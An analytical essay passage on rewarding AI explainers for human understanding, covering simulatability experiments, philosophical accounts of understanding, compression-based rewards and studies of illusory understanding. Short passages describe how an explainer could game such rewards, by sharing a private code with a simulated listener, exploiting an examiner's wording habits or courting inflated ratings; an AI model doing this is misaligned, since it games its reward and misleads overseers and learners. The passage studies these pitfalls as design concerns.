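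Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, a University of Copenhagen doctoral thesis, uses simulatability to compare explanations but does not train on it. In one task, a model checks claims against evidence, and the explanations highlight single words, pairs of words or pairs of phrases. For a claim about riots in "the most populous county in the USA", a single-word explanation might highlight only "USA", while a phrase-pair explanation can connect the whole description to "Los Angeles County" in the evidence. A second model then learns to imitate the first model's verdicts, with and without the explanations, and the simulatability score is the difference in its performance.

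Sun also measured how complex the explanations were, how well they agreed with people's highlighting, and how faithful they were to what drove the verdict. Pairs of phrases did best on most of these measures, which fits the idea that connections matter more than separate facts. But single words did better on one test of faithfulness, which measures how much the model's confidence falls when the highlighted text is removed.

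In another chapter of the thesis, Sun trained three models to prefer reasoning that scored well on one of six measures of faithfulness, then tested them on the other measures. Improvements on one measure often did not carry over to the others. A model rewarded for simulatability alone might similarly improve only on the questions its examiner tends to ask.

### Who chooses the questions

When Pres and colleagues repeated their experiment with another model, Qwen3-8B, it agreed to almost every request in the training set. A precise rule about what it would refuse then scored no higher than a vague one, because the set contained almost no refusals to test either rule against. An examiner who asked about the engine only at low loads would likewise give full marks to the answer "It never overheats."

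To avoid easy questions in their more varied tests, Hase and Potts kept only those on which the predictor and the model disagreed about the right answer. The predictor couldn't succeed by giving its own answer, so it had to use the model's reasoning.

Questions can also come from experiments. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and then edit the prompts to find out what caused it. In one case, a model had to explain a program with a function called randomNum(max, min). In 26 of 30 attempts, it said that randomNum(10, 2) gives numbers from 2 to 9, when it gives numbers from 2 to 11. When the agent renamed the inputs a and b, the model made this mistake only once in 30 attempts, which showed that the original names had misled it.

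Each edit of this kind yields a what-if question with a known answer. Karvonen and colleagues included edits that the agent had thought promising but that changed little, so the test covers details that barely matter as well as those that do.

They then gave a predictor access to three tools that describe a model's internal activity, but none improved its predictions. The descriptions usually covered both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour it affected, but hardly ever connected them. One tool's descriptions explicitly stated that the first caused the second for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. The predictor was in much the same position as the father who knows about the peanuts and the hives. Training models to answer the what-if questions worked well, but training them to write open-ended explanations of their own behaviour gave mixed results.

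Even with plenty of questions, an examiner has to decide which ones count. A driver mainly needs to know when to stop the car, while a mechanic needs to know which part to replace. Dellsén's account allows for this difference because the context determines which connections matter, but the examiner has to choose those connections before training begins.

### Judges that already know the answer

A language model that stands in for the person receiving an explanation may already know the subject. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how a simpler program would classify texts, such as film reviews or short biographies. They chose the texts so that the program classified half of them correctly. A language model that always gave the true answer would therefore match the program 50% of the time.

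On several sets of texts, judges that had seen no explanations or examples matched the model more than 70% of the time, so they must have shared many of its mistakes. Explanations added little, and their quality often seemed not to matter. On biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, judges did equally well with an explanation that listed "teeth" and "D.D.S." as signs that someone is a dentist and with one that listed only signs that someone is not, such as "Professor" and "Scholarship".

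Hiding the names of the categories made things worse in a different way. The judges had to choose between labels such as "Class 0" and "Class 1", so that they couldn't simply classify the texts themselves. But an "explanation" that only revealed that Class 0 meant "surgeon" beat every real explanation method, even though it contained no information about how the program made its decisions. These judges were fairly small models that did not reason before answering. Stronger models might use explanations better, but they would also know more to begin with.

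### Explaining the world instead

Most of these systems explain a model's behaviour, usually their own, so an examiner can easily test what-if questions by changing the prompt and running the model again. Other subjects can be harder to test. An examiner can study an engine in a simulation or on a test bench, but can't rerun the house fire with the electricity switched off. For a court ruling or a war, there may be no reliable way to find out what would have happened under different conditions.

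Prior knowledge is also a bigger problem, since a capable language model has been trained on a lot of text about engines. An examiner could invent a machine that appears in no model's training data, like the engine here, or test people who know little about the subject. The examiner would still need to compare their answers before and after the explanation.

An explainer can't simplify the world to make it easier to describe. An engine still depends on its load, thermostat and pump whatever the explainer says, unless the explainer is also allowed to repair it. If the explainer leaves out the pump, the listener will give wrong answers about broken pumps, and the explainer's reward will fall, as long as the examiner asks about them and knows the right answers. When examiners don't know the right answers, as with the causes of a war, they would have to judge answers by the theory they find most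 convincing. An explainer could then earn full marks by teaching that theory, whether or not it was true.

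## Whether understanding is only a longer list of true beliefs

Most what-if questions have answers that a person can believe, such as "the engine would still overheat with the radio off." Someone who wants to reward true belief can therefore add these answers to the list of beliefs being tested. If understanding is only a large stock of such beliefs, a long enough list already tests for it, and nobody has to choose between understanding and true belief as the goal.

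Several philosophers, known as reductionists, think that understanding is just knowledge. Knowledge requires more than true belief, but the additional requirements mostly concern how the person acquired the belief, which a score based on her answers can't detect. If the reductionists are right, such a score measures understanding about as well as it measures knowledge.

### More understanding as more knowledge

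On the simplest version of the view, a person understands why something happened if she knows that an explanation of it is correct. In *EMU Defended*, Khalifa breaks this down into knowing that the thing happened, that the facts which explain it are true, and what connects them. He offers this mainly as a challenge to those who think understanding takes more, since they have to show what his account leaves out.

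The house fire seems to count against his view, because the boy and his mother both know that faulty wiring caused the fire, but only she understands why it burned. Paulina Sliwa (2015), in *Understanding and Knowing*, replies that they don't know the same things. The mother already knew that electric heaters can set curtains alight and that people burn down houses for the insurance money. When she hears that it was the wiring, she can rule out these causes and wonder whether a fuse failed or a cable frayed. The boy may learn only that nobody lit the fire on purpose. For Sliwa, better understanding is more knowledge, so the boy understands a little, but less than his mother. Like Grimm, she thinks that a boy with no idea what faulty wiring is wouldn't know the cause either.

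Sliwa also appeals to ordinary speech. It sounds contradictory to say that someone understands why a drug works but doesn't know why it works. But it sounds fine to say that John knows why the house burned down and doesn't understand why. That seems to count against reductionism, but Sliwa thinks people who talk this way mean only that John knows a certain sentence to be true. They would also agree that there is something about the fire he doesn't know. This is a good point, though an opponent could say that John doesn't know *how* to do something with the fact he has.

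Grimm is a reductionist only in part, because he distinguishes seeing a dependence from accepting a true sentence about it.

If understanding is an amount of knowledge, we need a way to measure it. According to Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, Sliwa holds that a person understands why something is so when they have a *sufficient* amount of knowledge why it is so. This suggests a threshold, but Sliwa leaves open what to count.

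*Better Understanding, Understanding Better* (Wei 2026), a paper in formal logic, offers one way to rank explanations without counting facts. It gives understanding numbered levels. At level 1, a person has an explanation, such as "the thermostat is stuck". Level 2 stands for everyday understanding. In the earlier system Wei builds on, this level also required knowing why the explanation explains, in this case that a stuck thermostat keeps the coolant from the radiator. Higher levels stand for scientists' understanding, and someone with ideal understanding meets every level.

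Wei also ranks either-or explanations below specific ones. "Lightning, arson or a campfire started the forest fire" is true whichever of them did, but it doesn't identify the cause. A listener could believe twenty such claims, all of them true, and still have a poor explanation.

Wei holds that understanding is more than knowledge. But a reductionist could accept the earlier system, because it defines understanding why as knowing two layers of explanation. The logic also doesn't determine which explanations deserve a high level, since whoever applies it decides beforehand what makes one standard more demanding than another.

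### The child and the aeroplane

Newman (2013) argues in *EMU and inference* that more knowledge of facts will never be enough for understanding. He imagines telling his four-year-old daughter that air moves faster over the top of a wing than underneath it, and that the higher pressure below keeps the plane up. She knows what the words mean, trusts her father and can repeat the explanation. But when he asks how a hang-glider stays up, she stares at him.

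Newman's philosophy students hear the same explanation and see that it also covers hang-gliders. Some of them have studied physics and can work out what would happen if the wings were twice as large. Newman thinks the students differ from his daughter in being able to draw conclusions, which isn't the same as having another fact. Alison Hills makes a similar point. Someone can learn from a book that Tibbles is a cat, that Tibbles is a mammal, and that Tibbles is a mammal because she is a cat, without being able to make such connections on their own.

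Khalifa replies that the students simply know more explanations. They know that a difference in pressure holds up a hang-glider as well as a plane, and they probably know in more detail how the pressure produces lift. Any abilities they use are ones people need anyway to know that an explanation is correct.

But a student who had never thought about hang-gliders presumably worked out the answer when Newman asked. Khalifa describes what she knew afterwards, while Newman describes how she got there. The engine example shows why her reasoning matters. A listener could accept the rule, and accept that the load is high and the pump is broken, without concluding that the engine will overheat. Telling her that these facts together mean overheating only gives her one more fact to combine with the others, and at some point she has to draw the conclusion herself.

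This is a problem for reductionists only if knowledge is just a store of sentences. Emily Sullivan (2017), in *Understanding: not know-how*, argues that ordinary knowledge already requires ability. A good detective knows who committed a crime partly because he can tell reliable witnesses from unreliable ones. She contrasts this with centring clay on a potter's wheel, which nobody can be sure of managing no matter how many videos they have watched. Drawing a conclusion is much more like the detective's judgement than the potter's skill. So the fact that understanding requires abilities is no reason to think it differs from knowledge.

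Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, thinks this confuses the abilities people use to acquire knowledge with the ones they gain by understanding. In his example, Alice reads in a reliable textbook that ammonia molecules are polar (slightly more negative on one side than the other) because they are shaped like a three-sided pyramid. She needs good judgement to choose the textbook. But if she then learns that water molecules are bent, she may not be able to conclude that water is also polar. Morita thinks someone who understood the ammonia case could draw that conclusion.

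Another example, which Morita takes from the philosopher Hu, supports the reductionists. A child pushes a toy car and says it is moving because she pushed it, but she has no idea what would have happened if she hadn't. It seems wrong to say that she knows her push moved it. So even simple knowledge of a cause may require being able to answer one what-if question. Morita replies that anyone who has the concept of a cause can answer that question, whereas Alice needs something more specific to infer that water is polar. He is probably right about Alice, but Sliwa could still say that Alice lacks knowledge of how a molecule's shape affects its charge.

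In *Knowledge and understanding*, Pritchard denies that understanding reduces to knowledge, because he thinks people can have either without the other. He uses the house fire case to show that someone can know a cause without understanding. His claim that people can also understand without knowing depends on cases involving luck. He treats understanding as a cognitive achievement, roughly a success that a person owes to her own ability.

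Much of this dispute makes no difference to an examiner, who would give an answer about hang-gliders the same mark whether the listener already believed it or worked it out on the spot. It does matter whether the explainer could have supplied the answer in advance. If it couldn't, a score for true beliefs will measure the ability that Newman cares about.

### Sixteen answers or a million

An explainer could teach the invented engine by reciting all sixteen situations and their outcomes. A listener could memorize this list and get full marks, just like the listener who learned the rule, without noticing that the radio never matters. If the examiner asked about that, the explainer could add "the radio never matters" to the list.

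The memoriser has learned sixteen facts, and the other listener has learned only one, a rule from which the sixteen follow. Judged by the number of facts learned, the memoriser knows far more, but most people would say that she understands the engine less. Sliwa leaves this difficulty open, and it is hard to see how to resolve it without considering how the facts are connected.

Suppose the engine has twenty factors instead of four, including the air temperature, the age of the driver and the colour of the paint, each with two possible values. There are then 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible situations, and reciting them at one a second would take about twelve days. But if only the load, thermostat and pump matter, the rule is the same as before and still fits in a sentence.

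A listener who memorized a thousand of these situations and answered "no overheating" to everything else would be right about 62.5% of the time. She would do almost as well if she had memorized nothing and always said no. On fifty random questions, she would get about 31 right, while the listener with the rule would get all fifty.

Whether the two targets differ in practice therefore depends on the size of the engine. With four factors, an explainer that recites the answers does as well as one that teaches the rule if the target is true belief about the outcomes, but worse if the target is understanding. With twenty, there are too many answers to recite to a person, so rewarding true belief about randomly chosen situations would favour the same explanations as rewarding a grasp of the rule. For practical purposes, this counts in the reductionists' favour.

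This depends, however, on the listener's limits. A computer acting as the listener could store all 1,048,576 outcomes in 128 kilobytes, less than a typical photograph. Training with such a listener would put much less pressure on an explainer to find the rule, unless something penalized long explanations.

### Understanding as compression

In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld treats saving memory as central to understanding. On his account, one person understands something better than another if she can produce more useful information about it from a smaller, accurate representation. She also needs some sense of which information is relevant, since being able to list the fonts in a logic textbook doesn't help anyone understand logic.

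Wilkenfeld's main examples come from teaching. Just before an exam, a student may have memorised a proof of twenty or thirty steps that her teacher couldn't recite. The teacher remembers a few basic facts and strategies and can rebuild the proof from them. At graduate school, Wilkenfeld knew someone who had learned by heart a proof that a certain logical system never leads from truths to a falsehood, and who would have been lost if he had forgotten a single step.

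On Wilkenfeld's account, a good memory doesn't count against a person's understanding. He knows the multiplication table up to twelve by heart, and he also knows how to get any entry by repeated addition. His account doesn't need a special theory of the abilities that Hills emphasises, because constructing an explanation is the kind of thing people do when they unpack a compact representation. He also doesn't think understanding requires knowledge. He cites Hills's example of a student who correctly understands why Napoleon was a great general and then ignores a usually reliable teacher who denies that he was. The student may no longer know why Napoleon was a great general, but she still understands why he was.

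Single facts are harder for Wilkenfeld to account for. When he tells his six-year-old daughter that he is late because a meeting ran long, there seems to be nothing for her to compress. He answers that his account only ranks people by how well they understand. His wife has sat through such meetings, so she can generate more from the same sentence and understands his lateness better. Sliwa makes a similar point about the house fire, but she compares how much people know rather than how much they can generate.

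Wilkenfeld measures compression by description length, the number of bits needed to write something down. One bit settles one yes-or-no choice. Listing the engine's sixteen outcomes in a fixed order takes 16 bits, while the rule takes 11 for a listener who already knows how to read the notation. Two bits pick out one of the four factors, so naming three of them takes 6. Another 3 bits say which value of each factor matters, such as high or low load, and 2 more choose between "and" and "or" in two places. With twenty factors to choose from, naming each of the three takes 5 bits, so the rule grows to 20 bits while the list grows to 1,048,576.

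Most possible engines with twenty factors have no short rule, because there are far more such engines than short sentences to describe them. If an engine's outcomes followed no pattern, a person could only learn them as a list. On a compression account, nobody could understand such an engine very well, however many of its outcomes they knew.

### Kepler and the stenographer

If understanding is simply compression, any way of shortening the data should improve understanding. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, test this idea on the astronomer Tycho Brahe's records of the positions of the planets, which he collected over two decades. Johannes Kepler reduced these records to three laws. A clever stenographer could also shorten them by abbreviating recurring words and phrases, but we learn something new about the planets only from Kepler's laws.

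Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression results from understanding but is not the same thing. On their account, understanding something means having a mental model of how its parts are related that is good enough to make predictions. Someone who can predict the next observation doesn't have to store it separately, so a good model also shortens the records. Queloz and Beckmann call compression the "representational shadow" of understanding. The stenographer has also noticed a pattern, but in Brahe's notation.

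They express what people aim for in forming such a model as

minimise L(D_future | M) + λL(M)

Here M is the model and L(M) is its length in bits. D_future is the data the person will meet later, and L(D_future | M) is the length of what she would still have to write to describe that data, given the model. The number λ (lambda) sets how heavily a longer model is penalized. Queloz and Beckmann suggest that a physicist looking for a unifying law may want a high λ, while an ethnographer who cares about local detail may want a lower one.

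The first term measures surprise. If the model gives an outcome the probability p, recording that outcome takes −log₂ p bits. An outcome with a probability of one half takes 1 bit, one with a probability of one eighth takes 3, and one with a probability of 1 takes none. Apart from the choice of units, this is the logarithmic score that Pres and colleagues used for their imaginary coins. So the first term already rewards true belief, as long as the questions concern cases the listener hasn't seen. Compression adds a penalty for the length of the model.

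For the four-factor engine, with one future question about each situation, it works out as follows. The load listener says that the engine never overheats under a low load and does so 75% of the time under a high one. (The table allows her 2 bits to state the percentage.)

| What the listener has in mind | Bits for the model | Bits for surprises | Total, λ = 1 | Total, λ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
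| Nothing, so she answers 50% every time | 0 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| The load alone | 5 | 6.5 | 11.5 | 14 |
| The full rule | 11 | 0 | 11 | 16.5 |
| All sixteen outcomes | 16 | 0 | 16 | 24 |

Lower totals are better. The memorised list never beats the rule here, although both give perfect answers, and a score for correct answers does not show this difference. But the rule only just beats the load alone when λ is 1, and at 1.5 the listener would do better to ignore the thermostat and the pump. For the twenty-factor engine, by contrast, λ would have to exceed 35,000 before the load alone did better than the rule, if the listener had to answer for every situation.

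People can only learn from data they already have, so in practice they minimise the same sum over past observations. Suppose 22 measurements lie close to a simple curve. Someone could remember the simple curve with 22 small corrections, or a complicated curve that fits almost all the points. Wilkenfeld accepts that if these 22 points were all we cared about, remembering the complicated curve would give more understanding. Queloz and Beckmann avoid this problem by making future data the real aim. The complicated curve fits chance errors in the measurements, so it will predict new measurements badly.

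Considering future records doesn't quite rule out the stenographer, though, because the same words will recur and the same abbreviations would shorten next year's records too. Someone would still have to measure where Venus was, while Kepler could have calculated it. This difference is clear only if the data are the positions of the planets and not the text of the catalogue. Queloz and Beckmann agree that compression alone doesn't settle what a person has understood, and that we have to ask which structure she has captured.

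### Too short and too long

A short model can also be a bad one. In logic, the Sheffer stroke, written ↑, means "not both". Henry Sheffer showed in 1913 that it can do the work of "and", "or", "not" and "if", so logicians could in principle manage with a single connective. The philosopher Paul Humphreys used it to argue that reducing a theory to fewer basic elements doesn't always improve understanding. With L for high load, T for a stuck thermostat and P for a broken pump, the engine's rule becomes

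(L ↑ ((T ↑ T) ↑ (P ↑ P))) ↑ (L ↑ ((T ↑ T) ↑ (P ↑ P)))

This gives the right answer in all sixteen situations and uses only one connective, but few people could find the broken part with it. Queloz and Beckmann explain that the stroke reduces the number of connectives but lengthens almost everything written with it, so nothing is saved overall. Wilkenfeld says that most people could only memorise such a system. His fellow student's proof was about a logic whose only connective is the Sheffer stroke. But discovering that one connective is enough was a real advance for people studying logic, so whether a compression helps depends on what the person wants to do.

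A model can also predict extremely well but be too complicated for anyone to follow. Queloz and Beckmann call this opaque understanding, and they find it in large climate models and today's neural networks. They expect it when accuracy is the only pressure on a system. People face other pressures too, because they have limited memories and have to teach what they know and show others that they know it. Kepler's laws suit all these purposes, since a teacher can pass them on in a lesson, but the few billion numbers inside a neural network don't, however accurate their predictions are.

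Queloz and Beckmann call the opposite extreme schematic understanding. For example, a historian may explain the outbreak of a war with a simple account of political pressures and human motives. Others can learn this account quickly, but it predicts only a little.

An explainer's understanding of its subject may well be opaque. A neural network trained on thousands of engines could predict overheating very accurately without containing anything as simple as the rule. To teach a person, it would have to find a second, simpler model, which might be less accurate. Rewarding the explainer for its own predictions does not encourage it to find such a model, but rewarding it for the listener's predictions might.

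### A reward for compression

A compression reward for an explainer would measure how much less the listener is surprised by new cases after the explanation, minus a charge for what she has to remember:

reward = L(D_future | before) − L(D_future | after) − λL(M)

"Before" and "after" refer to the listener's beliefs, and M is the model she learns. If λ is 1 and the listener starts knowing nothing about the four-factor engine, teaching the rule scores 16 − 0 − 11, or 5. Reciting all sixteen outcomes scores 0, because she has to remember as much as she gains. Mentioning only the load scores 4.5.

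Neither Wilkenfeld nor Queloz and Beckmann propose training an explainer this way. Wilkenfeld thinks we could in principle quantify degrees of compression, and Queloz and Beckmann use their formula to describe how people learn. But Band and colleagues have already trained a model on part of such a reward, the logarithmic score for its readers' beliefs.

The penalty for length is harder to measure, because nobody can count the bits in a person's head. The easiest substitute is the length of the explanation, but the length needed depends on what the listener already knows. "It's like your old car, except that the pump matters too" may be enough for a listener who understands her old car, but it is useless otherwise. Penalizing long explanations would also encourage explainers to leave out examples and repetition, which may help people learn.

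An easier trick is possible with a simulated listener. The explainer and listener could share a private code, like the one Teneggi and colleagues suspected in their bird experiment, in which "type 7" stands for the whole rule. The message would be tiny and the answers perfect, as with the stenographer's method. Testing the explanations on a listener that has never trained with the explainer would reveal the code.

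Penalizing length also gives the explainer a reason to leave out whatever the test doesn't cover. If the thermostat happened to work in every practice question, leaving it out would shorten the explanation by 4 bits. If the examiner tended to describe overheating engines at greater length, the explainer could teach the listener to say yes to long questions. That short rule would capture the examiner's habit without teaching her anything about engines. Choosing situations at random and varying the wording would prevent both problems, but an examiner has to notice such a pattern before removing it.

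To discourage opaque explanations, an examiner could have the listener explain the engine to someone else in a few sentences, then test that second person. The listener could pass on the rule this way, but not a table of a million outcomes. However, the rule is so short that she could repeat it word for word without being able to use it herself, and the second person could still answer every question correctly.

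## Reconstructing and extending the reasoning

On ability accounts of understanding, a listener who can repeat the engine's rule but can't use it has a true belief but no understanding of the engine, because understanding why something happens means being able to do certain things with the reason. Most philosophers accept at least part of this. *Integrating Philosophy of Understanding With the Cognitive Sciences* (Khalifa, Islam and colleagues, 2022) reports that virtually all of them think a person can learn an accurate explanation by rote without understanding it. Newman's young daughter, who could repeat why a plane stays up but had no answer about hang-gliders, is an example. Philosophers also widely agree that she lacks an ability to reason, but they don't agree on which one.

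### Six abilities

Alison Hills has given the best-known list of the abilities that understanding requires, which she calls "cognitive control". Suppose that q is the reason why p. Someone who understands this believes that p and that q is the reason, and in the right circumstances she can also

1. follow another person's explanation of why p
2. explain why p in her own words
3. conclude from q that p, or that p is likely
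4. conclude from q* that p*, where q* and p* are similar to q and p but not the same
5. give q as the explanation when she learns that p
6. give q* as the explanation when she learns that p*.

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hills thinks these abilities let a person *treat* q as the reason why p, as well as believing that it is. All six are necessary, people can have them to different degrees, and some cases may call for further abilities. One of her examples is moral. Someone may accept on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, and have only a dim sense of how the second claim supports the first. (Sullivan, as before, would reply that ordinary knowledge already takes abilities of this kind.)

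Each ability suggests a test. In the table, p stands for "the engine overheated today" and q stands for "the thermostat was stuck while the load was high".

| Ability | A test for the engine's owner | How an explainer could get her through it by rote |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Follow an explanation | Read a mechanic's account and answer questions about it | Tell her beforehand what the account will say |
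| 2. Explain in her own words | Write down why the engine overheated | Give her a second wording to remember |
| 3. Go from reason to result | Say what this engine does with a high load and a stuck thermostat | Tell her that it overheats |
| 4. Do the same in a similar case | Predict what a different fault will do to a different engine | Guess the case in advance |
| 5. Go from result to reason | Say why this engine overheated | Tell her to blame the thermostat |
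| 6. Do the same in a similar case | Find out why a different engine overheated | Guess the case, or give her a checklist that happens to cover it |

Four of these tests concern the event the explainer has just explained, so a good memory is enough to pass them. Only the tests for abilities 4 and 6 are transfer tests, which use problems the explanation did not cover. The philosopher Christoph Baumberger has a shorter list, which Höhl discusses in *Scientific Understanding*, that also includes reasoning about similar cases in both directions. He grants that knowledge takes abilities too, such as memorising and quoting, but he doesn't think understanding needs those.

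### How similar is similar?

A transfer test should include some new cases where the answer changes. Morita's Alice, who had read why ammonia molecules are polar, could answer correctly about water just by assuming that all molecules are polar. An examiner who also asked about carbon dioxide would expose that assumption, because carbon dioxide isn't polar. Its three atoms lie in a straight line, so the pulls on its electrons cancel out.

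Morita also discusses a fire that started when some old 9-volt batteries touched the cardboard box they were in. Sullivan thinks that anyone who knows the cause could say that AA batteries would not have started it. Morita denies this, because a person who has learned only that the 9-volt batteries did it cannot tell what other batteries would have done. Morita seems to be right. A 9-volt battery has both terminals side by side on top, where one piece of metal can easily connect them. Someone who knows this can answer the question about AA batteries and also see why tape over the top might have prevented the fire.

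The same difference can separate two listeners who both answered all sixteen what-if questions about the engine correctly. One of them knows only the rule. The other also knows that a running engine produces heat, that coolant carries the heat to the radiator, and that a stuck thermostat or a broken pump interferes with this. Suppose the examiner then asks about a motorcycle standing in a traffic jam with its engine running. The motorcycle has no coolant, because air flowing over the engine cools it. The listener who knows only the rule may reason that a machine without a thermostat or a pump can't overheat. The other can work out that the engine could overheat because the air has stopped moving and no longer carries the heat away.

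An explainer that teaches the rule and one that also teaches the mechanism therefore do equally well on the what-if questions but can differ on the transfer test. Dellsén could reply that the listener who learned the mechanism has a more comprehensive model of what overheating depends on, and that a what-if examiner should have asked about the flow of coolant. That is fair, but the examiner would have had to think of coolant first. An examiner can find the gap by asking about a motorcycle, without knowing in advance what the listener is missing.

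For Morita, understanding depends on what someone has become able to do, not on how she came to believe something. This suits an examiner, who can test abilities but can rarely trace where a belief came from. But a test can also detect abilities the listener already had, for example from owning a motorcycle. As with what-if questions, the examiner therefore has to test her beforehand or compare her with people who heard no explanation.

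### Seeing the answer without working it out

Henk de Regt's test comes from physics. As Höhl reports it, a theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculation. A biologist who understands the lynx and hare model can expect the cycles without solving any equations, because she can see that plenty of hares will lead to more lynxes, that more lynxes will eat the hares faster than they breed, and that the lynxes will then starve.

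This rules out a kind of success that may satisfy Hills's list. A student who puts numbers into a formula can draw the right conclusions about new cases with no idea why the answers come out as they do. De Regt thinks that following a procedure isn't enough for understanding, which also takes skills that people learn through practice and can't fully put into words. If he is right, an explainer that gives its listener problems to try may do better than one that only tells her things.

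An examiner could use de Regt's idea by asking people to make rough predictions quickly and without paper. The questions would still have to be new, because people can also recall a memorised answer quickly. De Regt offers this as only one possible criterion, and what a person can predict quickly depends on her training and her field. Someone who needs ten minutes and a sketch to reach the right answer about the motorcycle doesn't obviously understand it less.

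Catherine Elgin also connects understanding with the ability to use it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups her with de Regt and Wilkenfeld as holding that people who grasp how things are connected can apply that grasp to new cases and draw new inferences. A practical version of the test would have the engine's owner drive up a long hill as the temperature gauge climbs. If she has understood why load matters, she will slow down or stop. But she could also do this because the explainer had told her to, without explaining why, so the examiner should choose a situation that calls for something other than the usual advice.

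Wilkenfeld's earlier work, which the Internet Encyclopedia describes, suggests a test that is harder to prepare for. He held then, before he turned to compression, that understanding something means having a mental representation of it that one can usefully modify, partly to correct small mistakes. The examiner could tell the owner that either a high load or a stuck thermostat is enough to overheat the engine, then show her a day when the thermostat was stuck, the load was low and the engine stayed cool. If she can use what she has learned, she should be able to correct the rule.

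Hills's six abilities do not include rejecting a bad explanation. Khalifa and colleagues, however, list three kinds of reasoning that philosophers associate with understanding: constructing or considering explanations, evaluating them, and answering what-if questions. An examiner could test the owner's ability to evaluate explanations by offering two accounts of today's overheating, one of which attributes it to the radio. This ability matters for people who rely on AI systems, since some of the explanations they receive will be wrong.

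Several of these tests favour people who are good with words. Höhl accepts this for science, where she thinks people show understanding by both noticing how things are related and putting an explanation into words. But a mechanic may find the fault in an unfamiliar engine in minutes and still explain it badly in writing. An examiner who scored only written explanations would mark her down, and an explainer trained on those scores would teach people to write well about engines, whether or not they could find the faults.

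The epistemologist Christoph Kelp has a more general objection. He imagines a being that knows everything, including which conclusions follow from which facts, but never draws an inference or makes a prediction. This being seems to understand everything, yet it does none of the things on these lists. A defender of ability accounts can deny that knowing everything would amount to understanding everything. She can also reply that people keep abilities they aren't using, as a swimmer does on dry land. In any case, the objection needn't trouble an examiner testing human listeners, because they know too little for it to apply to them.

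### Asking people whether they understand

For all these tests, the examiner has to invent new cases, find out the right answers and mark what people write. Asking listeners how well they understand would take much less work.

The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed in 2002 why this is a poor substitute. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how they first taught people to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. The participants then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, such as a zip and a can opener. They wrote a step-by-step explanation for each of four of these, in which each step caused the next. They also tried to answer a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. People rated their understanding lower after writing their explanations.

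Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth and have found it in children, experts and ordinary adults. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), film plots, or procedures (such as cooking pasta). So self-ratings are least reliable for mechanisms, which are what an explainer of engines is supposed to teach.

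One reason may be that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that they confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts make it work. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. A driver who knows when to stop the car could sincerely give herself a six for understanding the engine.

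Having people explain first and rate themselves afterwards doesn't fully solve the problem. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining an unrelated phenomenon also exposes the illusion. If trying to explain zips makes people less sure that they understand engines, their lower rating partly reflects a general loss of confidence and may still be a poor measure of how well they understand engines.

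Listening to an explanation may strengthen the illusion of understanding. *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding* argues that people who watch such videos are particularly prone to overrate their understanding, because they assume that following what they can observe means understanding the mechanism underneath. According to *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences*, people may also feel that they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI. The paper predicts that this illusion will grow as such access gets easier, though this is not yet a finding. Professional training may not protect people much either. *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding* (2009) argues that we should take seriously the possibility that scientists suffer from the illusion in their own work.

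### Higher ratings from AI explanations

In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (August 2026), Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel measured how AI-written explanations affect such ratings. They showed 128 people seven charts and images of the kind developers use to show what influenced an AI model's prediction. One was a heat map of a circuit board, with the areas that most influenced the model's verdict in yellow. Everyone saw all seven twice with a short description of the task and the data, once with GPT-5.6 Sol's explanation and once without. Half saw the explanations first. Each time, participants rated two statements from 1 to 5, one about understanding how the model works and one about trusting its prediction.

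| Average rating | Without the explanation | With the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 3.61 | 3.96 |
| Trust | 3.76 | 4.01 |

Ratings of understanding rose for all seven images, and rose most among people who seldom used such tools. The results were similar among the 75 participants who passed every attention check. But nobody took a test of their understanding, so the explanations may have taught people a good deal or only reassured them. Nor did anyone see a vague or irrelevant explanation for comparison, and such an explanation might have raised the ratings too. Khalifa and colleagues mention research in which irrelevant neuroscience misled laypeople judging explanations.

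Perceived understanding rose most for the circuit board, by 0.53 points. Its explanation covered what the colours meant and which part of the board to inspect, but included little about how the model produced its output. It also cited an earlier study in which heat maps had raised inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. This finding is a good reason to trust the system, but someone could learn it without understanding the system any better.

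Truss and colleagues found that almost all of the increase in trust went along with the increase in perceived understanding. They did not vary perceived understanding separately, so they can't be sure that it caused the increase in trust. If it did, people who only felt they understood would also have trusted the predictions more, including the wrong ones.

Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, or on a second model's predictions of those ratings. Suppose one explainer gives a smooth account of the engine and stops, and the listener rates her understanding at 6 out of 7. Another gives the same account and then asks her to explain it back. She finds that she can't say what the pump is for, so the explainer tells her, and she rates her understanding at 5. She learned more from the second explainer, but it earned a lower reward. Training on such ratings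 would make explainers less likely to ask people to explain things back, although asking is one of the best ways to find out what people have missed.

Ratings can still be useful. A listener who says she is lost is probably right, and an explainer should be able to respond to that. An examiner could also reward the explainer when the listener accurately predicts how many of ten new questions she will get right, but checking her prediction requires asking those questions, so the examiner could score her answers directly.

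### Taking the AI away

Even a test of real performance can mislead if the explainer is still there to help. The best-known experiment is *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each session, the students practised mathematics problems and then sat an exam on similar problems without help. One group practised with only their textbook and notes. A second group could also use GPT-4 through an ordinary chat window. A third group had a version of GPT-4 whose prompt included the correct solutions, teachers' advice about common mistakes, and instructions to give hints instead of answers.

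| Compared with textbook and notes | Practice, with help | Exam, alone |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 48% better | 17% worse |
| Version that gave hints | 127% better | No significant difference |

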